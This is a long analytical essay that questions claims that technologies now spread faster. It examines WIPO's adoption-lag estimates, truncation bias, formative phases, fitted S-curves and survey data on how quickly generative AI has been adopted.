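| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 25 of 34 | 117 | 178 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 of 139 | 51 | 111 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 of 121 | 39 | 103 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 86 of 118 | 65 | 69 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 of 62 | 56 | 68 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 of 73 | 14 | 19 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 of 64 | 14 | 19 |
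| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 of 26 | 37 | 40 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 32 of 53 | 23 | 38 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 of 45 | 6 | 10 |
| 2G | 1991 | 23 of 110 | 8 | 15 |
| 3G | 2001 | 43 of 87 | 7 | 12 |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 of 54 | 2 | 4 |

With so few countries per technology, the last column is practically the lag of the slowest one.

According to the paper's abstract, the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the table, where only 3G and 4G date from after 2000 and their lags average about 5 years. Technologies invented from 1950 onwards average 16.5 years, so "post-2000" is probably a slip for "post-1950". Technologies invented before 1950 average 55 years rather than 50.

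The three economists also fitted a trend in which a technology's lag is 1.11% shorter for each year later it was invented. The decline is 0.68% a year in 17 advanced economies and 1.22% in the rest. At a steady rate r, the lag halves in ln(2)/r years, which is about 62 years for the world, 102 for the advanced economies and 57 for the others. Unlike Comin and Hobijn's straight line, a percentage decline can never take the lag below zero. But the trends for the two groups cross for technologies invented around 1980, after which poorer countries would get new technologies before rich ones. That is hard to believe, so the two rates can't both have held for the whole period.

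WIPO has publicised much stronger claims. In a February 2026 press release, it said that digital technologies can reach users in virtually every country "within days rather than decades". Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) write in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* that "What once took a century now takes years."

### Three mobile networks

The claim of a recent acceleration comes from splitting the trend at 1990. For technologies invented before then, the lag falls by 0.92% a year, a rate that halves it in 75 years. For later ones it falls by 5.7% a year, which halves it in 12. *How do new technologies diffuse* describes this as adopting newer technologies about six times faster, but the sixfold difference is in the yearly decline in the lag.

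Only 2G, 3G and 4G date from after 1990. Their 90 country estimates share three invention years, so the trend line in effect runs through three points, at lags of 8, 7 and 2 years. Nearly all of the fall comes between 3G and 4G. The advanced economies have only 12 estimates, and their decline of 7% a year has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval would include zero. The paper advises caution about the 7% figure.

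Many estimates also failed the paper's quality rule, which required them to be plausible by Comin and Hobijn's standard and statistically significant at the 5% level. Overall, 57% passed, but only 39% (98 of 251) did for the three mobile networks. If the rule means significantly different from zero, a lag of 20 years with a standard error of 12 fails, while a lag of 60 years with the same standard error passes. Short lags would then be excluded more easily when the data are noisy. The economists kept 53% of the estimates for technologies from before 1950 and 83% of those for technologies from 1950 to 1983, so such a rule would mostly raise the average lag for older technologies and exaggerate the fall in lags.

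### Launch dates and invention dates

For mobile networks, the count starts at innovation, when customers could first use them, rather than at invention. It starts in 1991 for 2G, when a Finnish network launched, in 2001 for 3G, when public service began in Japan, and in 2009 for 4G, when it was first used commercially in Norway. By contrast, the count for solar power starts with the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and the count for mobile phones starts in 1973, ten years before anyone could buy one.

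A few years' difference matters a great deal when the lags are this short. Suppose engineers had each network working in trials five years before its launch. The average lags would then be 13, 12 and 7 years instead of 8, 7 and 2. A line through the logarithms of the three averages would fall by 3.3% a year instead of 7.4%. (The paper's 5.7% is lower because it comes from individual countries.)

4G is also probably not a separate technology. Comin and Hobijn treat a technology as a series of improved versions, so they would not count a better tractor as a new invention. If 4G is an improved version of the mobile phone, its lag should be measured from 1973, which means it took 38 years to arrive in the average country.

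Electric cars have the opposite problem, because their lag could be counted from a much earlier date. The paper counts from a prototype that General Motors displayed in 1973, but American and European firms were selling electric cars before 1914. Since the average arrival date in the estimates is 2010, counting from 1900 would make the lag 110 years, almost as long as for mechanical spindles. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) presents the same estimates, but elsewhere it starts its timeline for the electric-car battery in 1979, which would make the lag 31 years. The WIPO report also dates wind power from a 1957 prototype, while the paper uses a large Danish turbine of 1978. Using the earlier date would raise wind power's lag from 23 years to 44.

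The report's main chart ends with generative AI, which it also dates from a launch, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The report's chapter *How do new technologies diffuse* explains that generative AI is excluded from the analysis behind the other lags because long-run data do not exist yet.

### Coverage counted as use

The data for mobile networks count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they have a phone, while the data for computers and electric cars count machines that people have bought.

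This probably explains an odd result in *How do new technologies diffuse*. Developing economies use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, but the figure for 4G is 135%. The paper takes this as evidence that poorer countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile networks. They may well have, but the equation would give a high figure even if they hadn't, because predicted use rises with income while coverage cannot exceed 100% of the population. A poor country with the same coverage as a rich one will therefore seem to use 4G more than predicted for its income.

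### Slow cases that have not happened yet

Recent technologies also look fast because the slow ones have not yet reached widespread use and are missing from the data, a bias called right truncation. Epidemiologists face the same bias when they estimate the time from infection to symptoms during an outbreak, and it can be large. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of COVID-19 in early 2020 that estimated the average at 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one.

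The bias can also create a false trend, as Gilfillan suspected it had in his list of inventions. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Those who fell ill on 31 March must have died within five days, so their average time to death is shorter than for those who fell ill on 20 March, even if the disease has not changed. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* notes that the bias may be negligible for an outbreak as a whole but still matter when time is the explanatory variable. Time is the explanatory variable in studies of whether inventions spread faster than they used to.

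Suppose that every invention takes 10, 30 or 50 years to spread, with equal chances, and that this never changes. A researcher looking back from 2026 would find:

| Year of invention | Lags already complete by 2026 | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10, 30 and 50 years | 30 years |
| 1990 | 10 and 30 years | 20 years |
| 2010 | 10 years | 10 years |

The lag seems to have fallen by two-thirds in sixty years, although it is the same throughout.

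Grouping inventions by the year they finished spreading avoids this error, because every invention that finished in 2000, for example, is already visible. But the list has to start in some year. If it starts with inventions from 1950, the ones that finished in 1960 all took 10 years, those that finished in 1980 took 20 years on average, and those that finished from 2000 onwards took 30, so the lag seems to have tripled. The lag in Klein's list of chemical products moved in opposite directions in this way, depending on how the list was sorted.

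A list that goes back further solves that problem, but another remains if the number of inventions is growing. Suppose it doubles every 20 years, and lags of 10, 30 and 50 years are equally common. Among the inventions that reach widespread use in any given year, for every four that took 10 years there will be two that took 30 and one that took 50. Their average lag is about 21 years instead of 30. That average stays the same while growth is steady but falls if growth speeds up, so the lag again seems to shrink. Charniga and colleagues call this dynamical bias. They recommend grouping cases by the first event, here the invention, and correcting for truncation.

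One of the corrections that Seaman and colleagues review starts with the longest lag and works down. In the example, only the inventions of 1950 are old enough to have taken 50 years to reach widespread use, and a third of them did. The inventions of 1950 and 1990 are both old enough to have taken 30 years, and half of those that took 30 years or less took 30. So a third of all inventions take 50 years, half of the remaining two-thirds take 30, and the last third take 10. The mean is 30 years again, which is correct.

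This version of the method assumes that the lag has stayed the same, so it can estimate a typical lag but can't test for a trend. No correction can recover lags longer than the longest period of observation. If some inventions take 90 years to reach widespread use, we can't estimate how many from a list that begins in 1950.

### Where the records stop

The WIPO estimates seem to be truncated in this way. Comin and Hobijn used only series with more than ten years of data, and their data end in about 2003, so a country needed records going back to about 1993 to be included. This limits the measurable lag to about 20 years for mobile phones and personal computers, both counted from 1973, and to about 10 years for the Internet. The longest lags in the table are 19, 19 and 10 years, respectively.

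The series that the WIPO economists added end in 2023, so the same rule would require records starting by about 2013. The longest possible lags would then be 40 years for electric cars, 12 for 3G and 4 for 4G, which match the longest lags in the table. A country that first got 4G in 2016 would be missing. This would also help explain why the number of countries tried falls from 110 for 2G to 87 for 3G and 54 for 4G.

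The match may not have the same cause for every technology. A few of the solar estimates put arrival as late as 2022, so the rule can't have limited the lags in every case. The solar data go back to 1983, but the method seems to have dated arrival from the start of each country's boom rather than from its first panels. Still, it is unlikely to be a coincidence that six technologies have their longest lags at or next to the limit.

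If the limit is real, it weakens the evidence that adoption sped up after 1990. Under the rule, a 2G lag could be as long as 22 years, and the longest is 15, so truncation hardly affects the 2G average of 8 years. A 4G lag could be no longer than about 4 years, so the 4G average would have been below 8 however slowly the network had spread.

Records that begin late cause the opposite error, making lags look too long. For tractors, the median lag and the 99th percentile are both 69 years, which would mean that tractors arrived in about half the countries in 1961. For fertiliser, counted from 1910, both figures are 51 years, which also gives 1961. Many countries' records probably begin in that year, though their farmers already had tractors and fertiliser. If so, the true lags for these older technologies are shorter than the estimates, and the fall in lags from old to new technologies is smaller.

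### What remains of the fall

One can use the lags in *How do new technologies diffuse* to recalculate the average for each period, weighting each technology-country pair equally.

| Years of invention | Technologies | Mean lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1779–1855 | 7 | 78 |
| 1876–1885 | 4 | 44 |
| 1892–1924 | 7 | 45 |
| 1950–1983 | 10 | 20 |
| 1991–2009 | 3 | 6 |

Truncation is least likely to explain the drop from 78 years to 44, because even for the technologies of 1885, slow cases had more than a century to appear before the data ended. Late records could still account for part of the drop, since many poorer countries kept few statistics in the nineteenth century. The average then stays level for about forty years of inventions, although the third row would be 38 years without tractors and fertiliser.

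Truncation probably exaggerates the next drop, from 45 years to 20. The paper has data on mobile phones for only 73 of the 139 countries, but nearly every country had a mobile network by 2003. If the other 66 countries had all waited until that year, 30 years after the first call, the mean lag would rise from 14 years to about 22, which is still less than half the telephone's 51. The same assumption for the Internet would raise the mean from 6 years to about 15. So even allowing for the missing cases, mobile phones and the Internet reached most countries sooner than the telephone had.

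The average for 1950–1983, however, combines a mean lag of 39 years for solar power, wind power and electric cars with a mean of 13 years for the other seven technologies. By these estimates, solar power took longer to arrive in the average country than the telephone did, despite being invented 78 years later. The average for a period therefore depends a good deal on which technologies the researchers included, as it did with Lynn's mix of consumer and industrial goods.

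The last drop, to 6 years, is the least reliable because it depends on launch dates, coverage and truncated records. Without the three mobile networks, which leaves technologies invented before 1990, the lag shortened by 0.92% a year. In the advanced economies it shortened by 0.57% a year, a rate at which it would take about 120 years to halve. Even these rates may be somewhat too high, because they include truncated lags for mobile phones, computers and the Internet.

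### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from lists of inventions drawn up at the time, including ones that later failed. Researchers would date each invention from its first working demonstration, ideally without knowing how long it took to spread. They would measure the lag to the same endpoint for every invention, such as adoption by a tenth of the people or firms that could benefit. They would compare similar kinds of technology and treat the number of technologies as the sample size, since 31 technologies are a small sample however many countries adopt them.

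Researchers would also need to observe each period's inventions for the same length of time. They would measure the share of each decade's inventions that had spread within, say, 16 years, instead of averaging the lags that have ended. In the example with lags of 10, 30 and 50 years, that share is a third for 1950, 1990 and 2010, so the false trend disappears.

WIPO comes closer to this with patents. It measures how long a patent waits for its first citation by a patent from another country, counting only citations within five years and leaving out the most recent years because their data are incomplete. The average wait fell from about 2.8 years in the early 1970s to less than 2 years by 2020. WIPO describes this as a halving, although a fall from 2.8 to 2 is only about 30%. Because the figures exclude patents without a foreign citation in those five years, they don't show whether slow cases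 have become rarer. A citation is also at most a sign that someone abroad knew about an invention, not that anyone there used it.

A larger sample does not make up for a short period of observation. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) follows 201,710 technologies in patent records, but only 34.2% of them have the 20 years of observation that the study calls for. The curves for the newer ones go flat after 2022 because the data end there. Any test run in 2026 with a 20-year window would have to leave out everything invented after 2006, including 4G by WIPO's date.

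## Which technologies spread slowly and which fast, 2016 to 2026

*How do new technologies diffuse* found average adoption lags of 56 years for solar power, 37 for electric cars and 23 for wind power, among the longest for the newer technologies it covered. An average over all technologies hides such differences, and several groups of researchers have studied which kinds of technology spread slowly. Many focus on energy, because climate plans depend on how soon low-carbon technologies can spread widely.

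### The formative phase

Before a technology begins to spread widely, it usually spends years in trials and small early markets, a period researchers call the formative phase. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured this phase for sixteen technologies that produce or use energy, from steam engines to mobile phones.

Bento and Wilson considered several start dates, including the first prototype and the first commercial use, and chose the first product sold as part of a continuing series. For the end, they chose the year in which 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. The sociologist Everett Rogers had called this first 2.5% the "innovators", people who will take a risk on something unproven. Bento and Wilson took each technology's dates from its early markets, such as Denmark for wind power and China for electric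 bicycles.

| Technology | Start | End | Formative phase (years) | Longest estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines | 1717 | 1802 | 85 | 168 |
| Steamships | 1811 | 1830 | 19 | 114 |
| Steam locomotives | 1825 | 1846 | 21 | 96 |
| Bicycles | 1861 | 1886 | 25 | 83 |
| Cars | 1888 | 1911 | 23 | 82 |
| Motorcycles | 1900 | 1921 | 21 | 71 |
| Natural gas power | 1903 | 1928 | 25 | 71 |
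| Coal power | 1908 | 1917 | 9 | 79 |
| Washing machines | 1908 | 1923 | 15 | 58 |
| Catalytic cracking in refineries | – | – | 4 | 5 |
| Jet aircraft | 1952 | 1959 | 7 | 40 |
| Nuclear power | 1954 | 1967 | 13 | 22 |
| Electric bicycles | 1970 | 2005 | 35 | 114 |
| Wind power | 1977 | 1992 | 15 | 115 |
| Mobile phones | 1979 | 1993 | 14 | 55 |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | 1980 | 2000 | 20 | 27 |

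The mean formative phase is 22 years, or 18 without the stationary steam engine. The last column measures the time from the earliest possible start to the latest possible end, and its mean is 75 years. The start date matters most for technologies that had an early false start. Wind turbines first generated electricity commercially in 1891, and counting from then would make wind power's formative phase 101 years instead of 15. Coal power's 9-year phase excludes the quarter-century after Edison's first station opened in 1882.

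Bento and Wilson also calculated the 2.5% mark differently for different technologies, measuring cars against the number of American households, wind power against all Danish electricity, and coal power against the number of power plants in use. Differences of a few years between technologies are therefore not very meaningful.

Formative phases showed no clear sign of getting shorter. The eight technologies that started between 1811 and 1908 averaged 20 years, and the four that started between 1970 and 1980 averaged 21. The sample includes only technologies that had reached a mass market, so slow recent ones are missing. That should make the recent average too short, yet it is no shorter than the older one.

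### What makes a formative phase long

Bento and Wilson expected formative phases to be shorter for technologies that fit into existing systems, as a wind turbine can feed an existing grid. Those phases averaged 17 years, compared with 31 for technologies that needed new infrastructure or new habits. But they sorted the technologies by judgement and tested the difference at an 80% confidence level, which is much looser than the usual 95%. The second group also has only six members, and most of the difference comes from one of them, the eighteenth-century stationary steam engine. The other five average about 20 years.

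Environmental technologies had longer formative phases than others, 24 years compared with 15. One of the four environmental technologies was the ordinary bicycle of 1861, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of modern environmental policy. Technologies with long and short lifetimes both had formative phases averaging 22 years. Bento and Wilson had expected small or short-lived products to have shorter formative phases, because engineers can build and test more of them, but the data didn't support this.

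Catalytic cracking, jet aircraft and nuclear power had the shortest formative phases, though they are among the largest and most complex technologies. Bento and Wilson attribute this to the Second World War and its aftermath, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their patents and designs. This is plausible, but the count for jets starts with the Comet airliner in 1952, and the count for nuclear power in 1954. Military programmes had already paid for much of the early experimentation by then, so these phases look short partly because the counts leave out that earlier work. For catalytic cracking, Bento and Wilson had neither of their preferred dates, so they used others.

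### From invention to a fifth of peak use

The formative phase leaves out the years before serial production and most of the spread afterwards. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured a longer interval for 13 technologies, from the first laboratory test of a prototype until use reached 20% of its peak, or 20% of its current level if it was still growing. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car.

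Gross and colleagues split the interval at the first sale, or at the first commercial power station for electricity.

| Median years | Before first sale | From first sale to 20% of peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four electricity technologies | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Nine consumer and end-use products | 12 | 15 | 27 |

Most of the difference between the two groups arises before the first sale, and solar power is the clearest case. Gross and colleagues count from the Bell Labs cell of 1954 and date solar power's market introduction in Germany to 1991. It reached 20% of its German peak in 2009, so 37 of the 55 years passed before there was a market for solar power on the grid.

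Regulation also slowed the spread of one of the four electricity technologies. Combined-cycle gas plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, took 46 years to reach widespread use in Britain. European rules restricted the use of gas for power from 1975 to 1990. After the restriction ended, the plants reached 20% of their peak capacity in only five years.

The car's 69 years come mainly from the 20% rule. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014 and did not have a fifth of that number until 1954, long after cars had replaced horses. Growth in population and incomes kept raising the peak. For technologies that are still spreading, the rule makes the lag look too short, as Gross and colleagues warn. If use later doubles, what looked like 20% of the peak was really 10%. On a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.16 a year, the true 20% mark would come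 five years later.

LED lights made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not reached widespread use by the study's definition. Gross and colleagues still included them at 24 years, the time since their invention. The overall median stays at 32 years only if LEDs reached the 20% mark by 2024.

A lower threshold gives shorter lags, but some are still very long. WIPO's *Diffusion of clean technologies* measures the time from prototype to a 1% market share. By that measure, nuclear power in France took less than 20 years, about half the 39 years that Gross and colleagues found. Solar power still took more than half a century, and direct reduced iron, made from ore without melting it, took six decades.

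### Fitting curves to 130 technologies

With 13 or 16 technologies, one unusual case can change an average by several years. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) used the much larger Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset. They began with 5,990 national series for 130 technologies, from canals and vaccines to mobile phones, in 228 countries and territories.

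A computer program fitted a logistic curve to each series by adjusting the curve's ceiling, midpoint and steepness, k. The steepness doesn't depend on whether the data are in tonnes, kilowatts or subscribers, so it can be compared across technologies. The median k was 0.16, which corresponds to a growth duration of 27.5 years.

Greene and colleagues kept only the series that fitted a logistic curve with an R² of at least 95% and a growth rate, k, between 0 and 1. This left 1,750 series, 29% of the total, covering 112 technologies. (The methods section of the unedited early version gives 1,555 of 5,599.) The upper limit on k excludes any series that went from 10% to 90% in less than 4.4 years. Hybrid corn in Griliches's fastest districts would have been right at that limit.

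Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, give some support for using one shape for so many technologies. They found that 120 mature technologies followed very similar S-curves, though a slightly lopsided curve fitted better than the logistic. Wind and solar power may be exceptions. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) finds that they go through long periods of steady growth with bursts and slowdowns, and that fitted S-curves predict their growth less well than measures designed for those phases. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating an S-curve as a cause of growth or a law that technologies must follow.

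### From 44 years to 7

Greene and colleagues found that newer technologies spread faster. The median growth duration was 44 years for the oldest technology in the data, first sold in 1743, and 7.2 years for the newest, first sold in 2011. The corresponding growth rates (k) were 0.10 and 0.61.

These figures describe the two ends of the range, and the trend between them is more gradual. Across all the series, k rises by about 0.002 for each later year of first sale, but this estimate counts a technology with data for a hundred countries a hundred times. When each technology counts once, k rises by only about 0.001 per year. Over the 268 years from 1743 to 2011, that would add about 0.27 to k, roughly half the difference between the oldest and newest technologies. The trend is still statistically significant, and its 98 technologies are a much better basis than the three mobile networks behind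 WIPO's claim of a recent acceleration.

The data are also thin for recent decades. Three-quarters of the series with a known date belong to technologies first sold by 1936, and half to technologies first sold by 1887. Since each technology has a single date for the whole world, a country that adopted an old technology in the 1980s is still counted under the old date. If all technologies spread faster in the later twentieth century, this dating method would hide some of the speed-up rather than create it.

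Another worry is that many newer technologies have not finished spreading, so curves fitted to their data may be wrong. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, tested this on simulated data with known curves. When he used only the first 5% of the spread, the typical estimate of the ceiling was too low, and it usually stayed too low until 30 to 40% of the curve was visible. Estimates of the steepness were about right, as long as the method suited the random errors in the data. For real technologies, a different method using only the first 5% underestimated the steepness by about a quarter.

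Unfinished curves can make a technology look slower as well as faster, so they don't seem to be an obvious cause of the speed-up. But they make individual figures for young technologies unreliable. Greene and colleagues fitted the curve by non-linear least squares, which gave widely varying ceilings when Wagenvoort used it on the early part of his simulated curves. They required a close fit, but that doesn't solve the problem, because several quite different curves can fit the early years equally well.

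### Traits of fast and slow technologies

Greene and colleagues recorded several traits for each technology and compared their median steepness. The table converts those medians into growth durations.

| Trait | Faster group (years) | Slower group (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simple: 23 | Complex: 37 |
| Design | Standardised: 23 | Customised: 40 |
| Main buyers | Individuals: 20 | Firms: 27 |
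| Existing technology to replace | No: 20 | Yes: 34 |
| Needs a feedstock, such as fuel or raw material | No: 26 | Yes: 37 |

Technologies also spread faster if a unit cost less, if they used less material per dollar of value, and if they wore out sooner. A short life gives buyers more occasions to choose something new. A technology whose units cost ten times as much has a k about 0.023 lower, which would lengthen a growth duration of 27.5 years to about 32. Unit cost, material use and lifetime each explain only 6 or 7% of the variation in speed. The most expensive and material-heavy technologies, however, spread somewhat faster than those just below them.

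Unit cost, material use and lifetime have no significant link with speed among the 61 technologies bought mainly by firms. Individuals adopt faster than firms partly because of what they buy. When Greene and colleagues compared technologies of the same unit cost, firms adopted faster. Technologies sold to both firms and individuals were the slowest, with a growth duration of 37 years, although Greene and colleagues had expected them to benefit from having two markets.

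Their finding that technologies in HATCH spread more slowly when they replaced something seems to contradict the earlier studies. Bento and Wilson found shorter formative phases for technologies that fit into existing systems, and Gross and colleagues found that replacement consumer products took 27 years while entirely new ones took 35.5. But the studies measure different periods in a technology's spread. A new kind of product may take a long time to find its first users and then spread quickly because buyers have no old equipment to replace. A replacement may find its first buyers easily but spread slowly afterward because other buyers keep their old equipment until it wears out, as American factories did before switching to electric motors. No one seems to have tested this explanation by following the same technologies through both periods.

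The median growth duration for energy supply technologies in HATCH is 17 years, the same as for digital technologies, while the median for infrastructure is 55. The 55 years that solar power took in Germany include the decades before it started to spread, which growth duration leaves out.

Country traits explained less than technology traits. State capacity, a measure of how well a government can carry out its policies, explained only 2% of the variation in speed, and research spending had no significant link with speed. The year of first sale explained 27% on its own, and no combination of traits that Greene and colleagues tried explained more than 32%, so the other traits added little. At least two-thirds of the variation comes from something else, which might include prices, policies or a technology's history in one country.

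### A faster world or a different mix

Newer technologies in HATCH also tend to be cheaper per unit, with a correlation of −0.5 between unit cost and year of first sale. Some of the speed-up could therefore come from a change in what people invent. If a list of technologies changed from all infrastructure to all digital, its typical growth duration would fall from 55 years to 17 even if neither kind spread faster than before. Van den Bulte found that changes in the mix of products, together with changes in income and population, explained nearly all the acceleration in the spread of American household goods.

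Greene and colleagues checked for this by holding unit cost, material use and lifetime constant, one at a time. In every case, technologies first sold later still spread faster. The same was true in a model that held unit cost, state capacity and type of government constant together. State capacity is closely correlated with income per person (0.88), so the trend probably isn't just due to richer countries adopting newer technologies.

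This rules out the simplest version of the argument, in which technologies spread faster only because their units have become cheaper, lighter or shorter-lived, but a combination of changes could still explain the faster spread. A mobile phone differs from a railway in unit cost, material use, lifetime, who buys it and whether the design is standard. Holding one of these constant still lets the others change with the year. None of the combined models in the paper holds a technology's sector, type of buyer or complexity constant alongside its year of first sale.

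Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues (2025), in *Technological progress at national level*, also found that adoption had sped up in 27 technology datasets, especially in information and communication technologies. That could mean that digital technologies now spread faster than they used to, or that they always spread fast and there are now more of them. To tell which, researchers would have to compare older and newer technologies within the same sector, but there are few old digital technologies to compare.

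The older records may also be a biased sample. Greene and colleagues point out that HATCH's older technologies may be more complex and more radical than its newer ones, because statistical offices now track minor products that nobody would have counted in the nineteenth century. A dataset that runs from railways to podcasts would show a speed-up even if comparable technologies had always spread at the same rate.

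## How fast generative AI has spread, 2022 to December 2026

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Neither Greene and colleagues nor the WIPO economists measured its spread. Most people first heard of it through ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. There are now four years of user figures, enough to measure the first part of generative AI's spread.

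### Where the clock starts

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals. OpenAI began selling programmers access to GPT-3, a model that could write fluent text, in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022.

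| Clock starts | Half of working-age Americans use it (2025) | A quarter of American employers use it (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (1958) | 67 years | 68 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-3 on sale (2020) | 5 | 6 |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 3 | 4 |

None of the four clearly marks the invention of generative AI. The perceptron sorted cards and could not generate anything, and Google's researchers first used the transformer for translation. GPT-3 is the best candidate for marking the innovation, since customers paid for it, and ChatGPT was the first version for the general public. People who say that AI has spread faster than anything before it usually count from ChatGPT. The WIPO economists dated 4G the same way, but they did not date solar power that way.

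The start date affects comparisons with older trends too. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extends past adoption trends to 2022 and estimates an expected adoption time of about ten years, give or take five depending on the threshold. Epoch estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch. ChatGPT probably reached that level sooner, because a survey from April 2024 already found 18% of adults using it every week. But if the count starts at the invention of the transformer, AI took about seven years to reach 10%, which is not far from the trend.

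### First use by individuals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on stage in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI's recap of its September 2026 conference gives 1.2 billion weekly users. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so that is roughly one in seven.

These are OpenAI's own counts, and they aren't exactly comparable because the first two cover ChatGPT and the last covers all of the company's products. They may count someone with two accounts twice, and they leave out people who use only a rival's chatbot.

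Growth has slowed. The number of users doubled about every eight months between late 2023 and October 2025, but at the following year's pace, doubling would take about 20 months. CTV News reports that OpenAI reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and had expected to pass a billion sooner than it did, but faced more competition. The three counts are too few to forecast reliably where growth will level off. A logistic curve through them levels off at about 1.4 billion, but such a curve has three parameters and can fit almost any three rising points. Ceilings fitted this early also tend to be too low, as they were in Wagenvoort's simulations.

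Surveys give a better idea of how many people use any generative AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter. Their survey copies much of the government's monthly labour survey. People count as users if they answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" or to the same question about use outside the job. The share of users rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026, according to their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

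The online panel's figure for ChatGPT in late 2024, 29%, was close to the 27% that the Pew Research Center found in February 2024. Pew recruited people by post and included some without Internet access, whereas an online panel might attract people who like new technology.

About 45% of working-age adults took up generative AI in the 21 months between ChatGPT's launch and the August 2024 survey. Over the next 21 months, to the May 2026 survey, about 31% of the remaining non-users did. In the Bass model, the share of non-users who adopt in a given period should rise as the number of users grows. Generative AI instead had an unusually high p (adoption that doesn't depend on other users) and shows little sign so far of the high q (imitation) that marked newer household products.

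Generative AI reached 45% unusually quickly, but its growth since then has not been especially fast. If everyone eventually uses it, the rise from 45% to 62% in 21 months implies a growth duration of about 11 years. If use levels off at 80%, the duration is about 8 years. Van den Bulte's figure for household products from about 1980 was 6.9 years.

Estimates also depend on how surveys define a user. A Census Bureau survey from June 2025, described in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), put the figure at 57%, but it counted adults as users if anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. That should give a much higher rate than asking people about their own use, yet Bick and his co-authors found between 52% and 55% that summer, perhaps because their question sets no time limit. Surveys of AI use at work differ even on whether it is rising or falling. The Stanford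 Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites one that found a recent fall and two that found continued growth towards 50% of workers.

### The personal computer and the Internet at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the spread of generative AI with that of the PC and the Internet, counting each from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the Internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the work, which has the same title, generative AI reached nearly 40% of working-age adults in two years, while the Internet took about five years to reach a similar level and the PC about twelve.

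The table compares the latest AI figures, from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), with those for older technologies at nearly the same age. The Internet figure is an interpolation between 20% in year two and 60% in year seven.

| | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the figures | 1984 | Late 1998 | May 2026 |
| Age | 3 years | 3½ years | 3½ years |
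| Who counts | Adults aged 18–64 | All ages | Adults aged 18–64 |
| What counts as use | Using "a computer" at work or at home | Estimated access, from subscriber data | Answering yes to "Do you use Generative AI" |
| Share using it | 20% | About 32% | 62% |
| Share of workers using it at work | 25% | – | 45% |
| Share using it outside work | 5% | – | 55% |

Generative AI is well ahead of both the PC and the Internet, by a margin too large for differences in definition to explain. The Internet figure includes children and pensioners, which lowers it and makes generative AI's lead look bigger than it was. The computer question covered any computer, so a clerk using a terminal on a mainframe older than the IBM PC could answer yes. This makes the PC's spread look faster than it was, and generative AI's lead smaller.

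The PC's start date is the least certain of the three. The Apple II and two other popular home computers went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, computers were seven years old when a quarter of workers used them, and took about 16 years to reach 40% of adults. Bick and colleagues mention this, and say they based their dates partly on ChatGPT's answers.

The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gave an overall adoption rate of 39.6% for late 2024 and found that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. The journal version revises that rate to 45% and finds that AI spread faster at work than the PC did. By the later figures, 33% of workers were using AI for their jobs in August 2024.

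Most of AI's lead came from use outside work, probably because it cost less. A household had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer in 1984, and needed a modem and a subscription to use the internet in 1998. ChatGPT had a free version that ran on the phones and computers people already had, much as later electrical goods only needed a socket. When ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted just over 50 million subscribers, or about one in 18. Using a computer in 1984 usually meant that somebody had paid a lot for it, so the figures of 62% for AI and 20% for the computer don't reflect the same financial commitment.

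### Firms and the wording of the question

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 reply. It has asked them about AI since September 2023, in three different ways.

- Until the autumn of 2025, the question was whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks.
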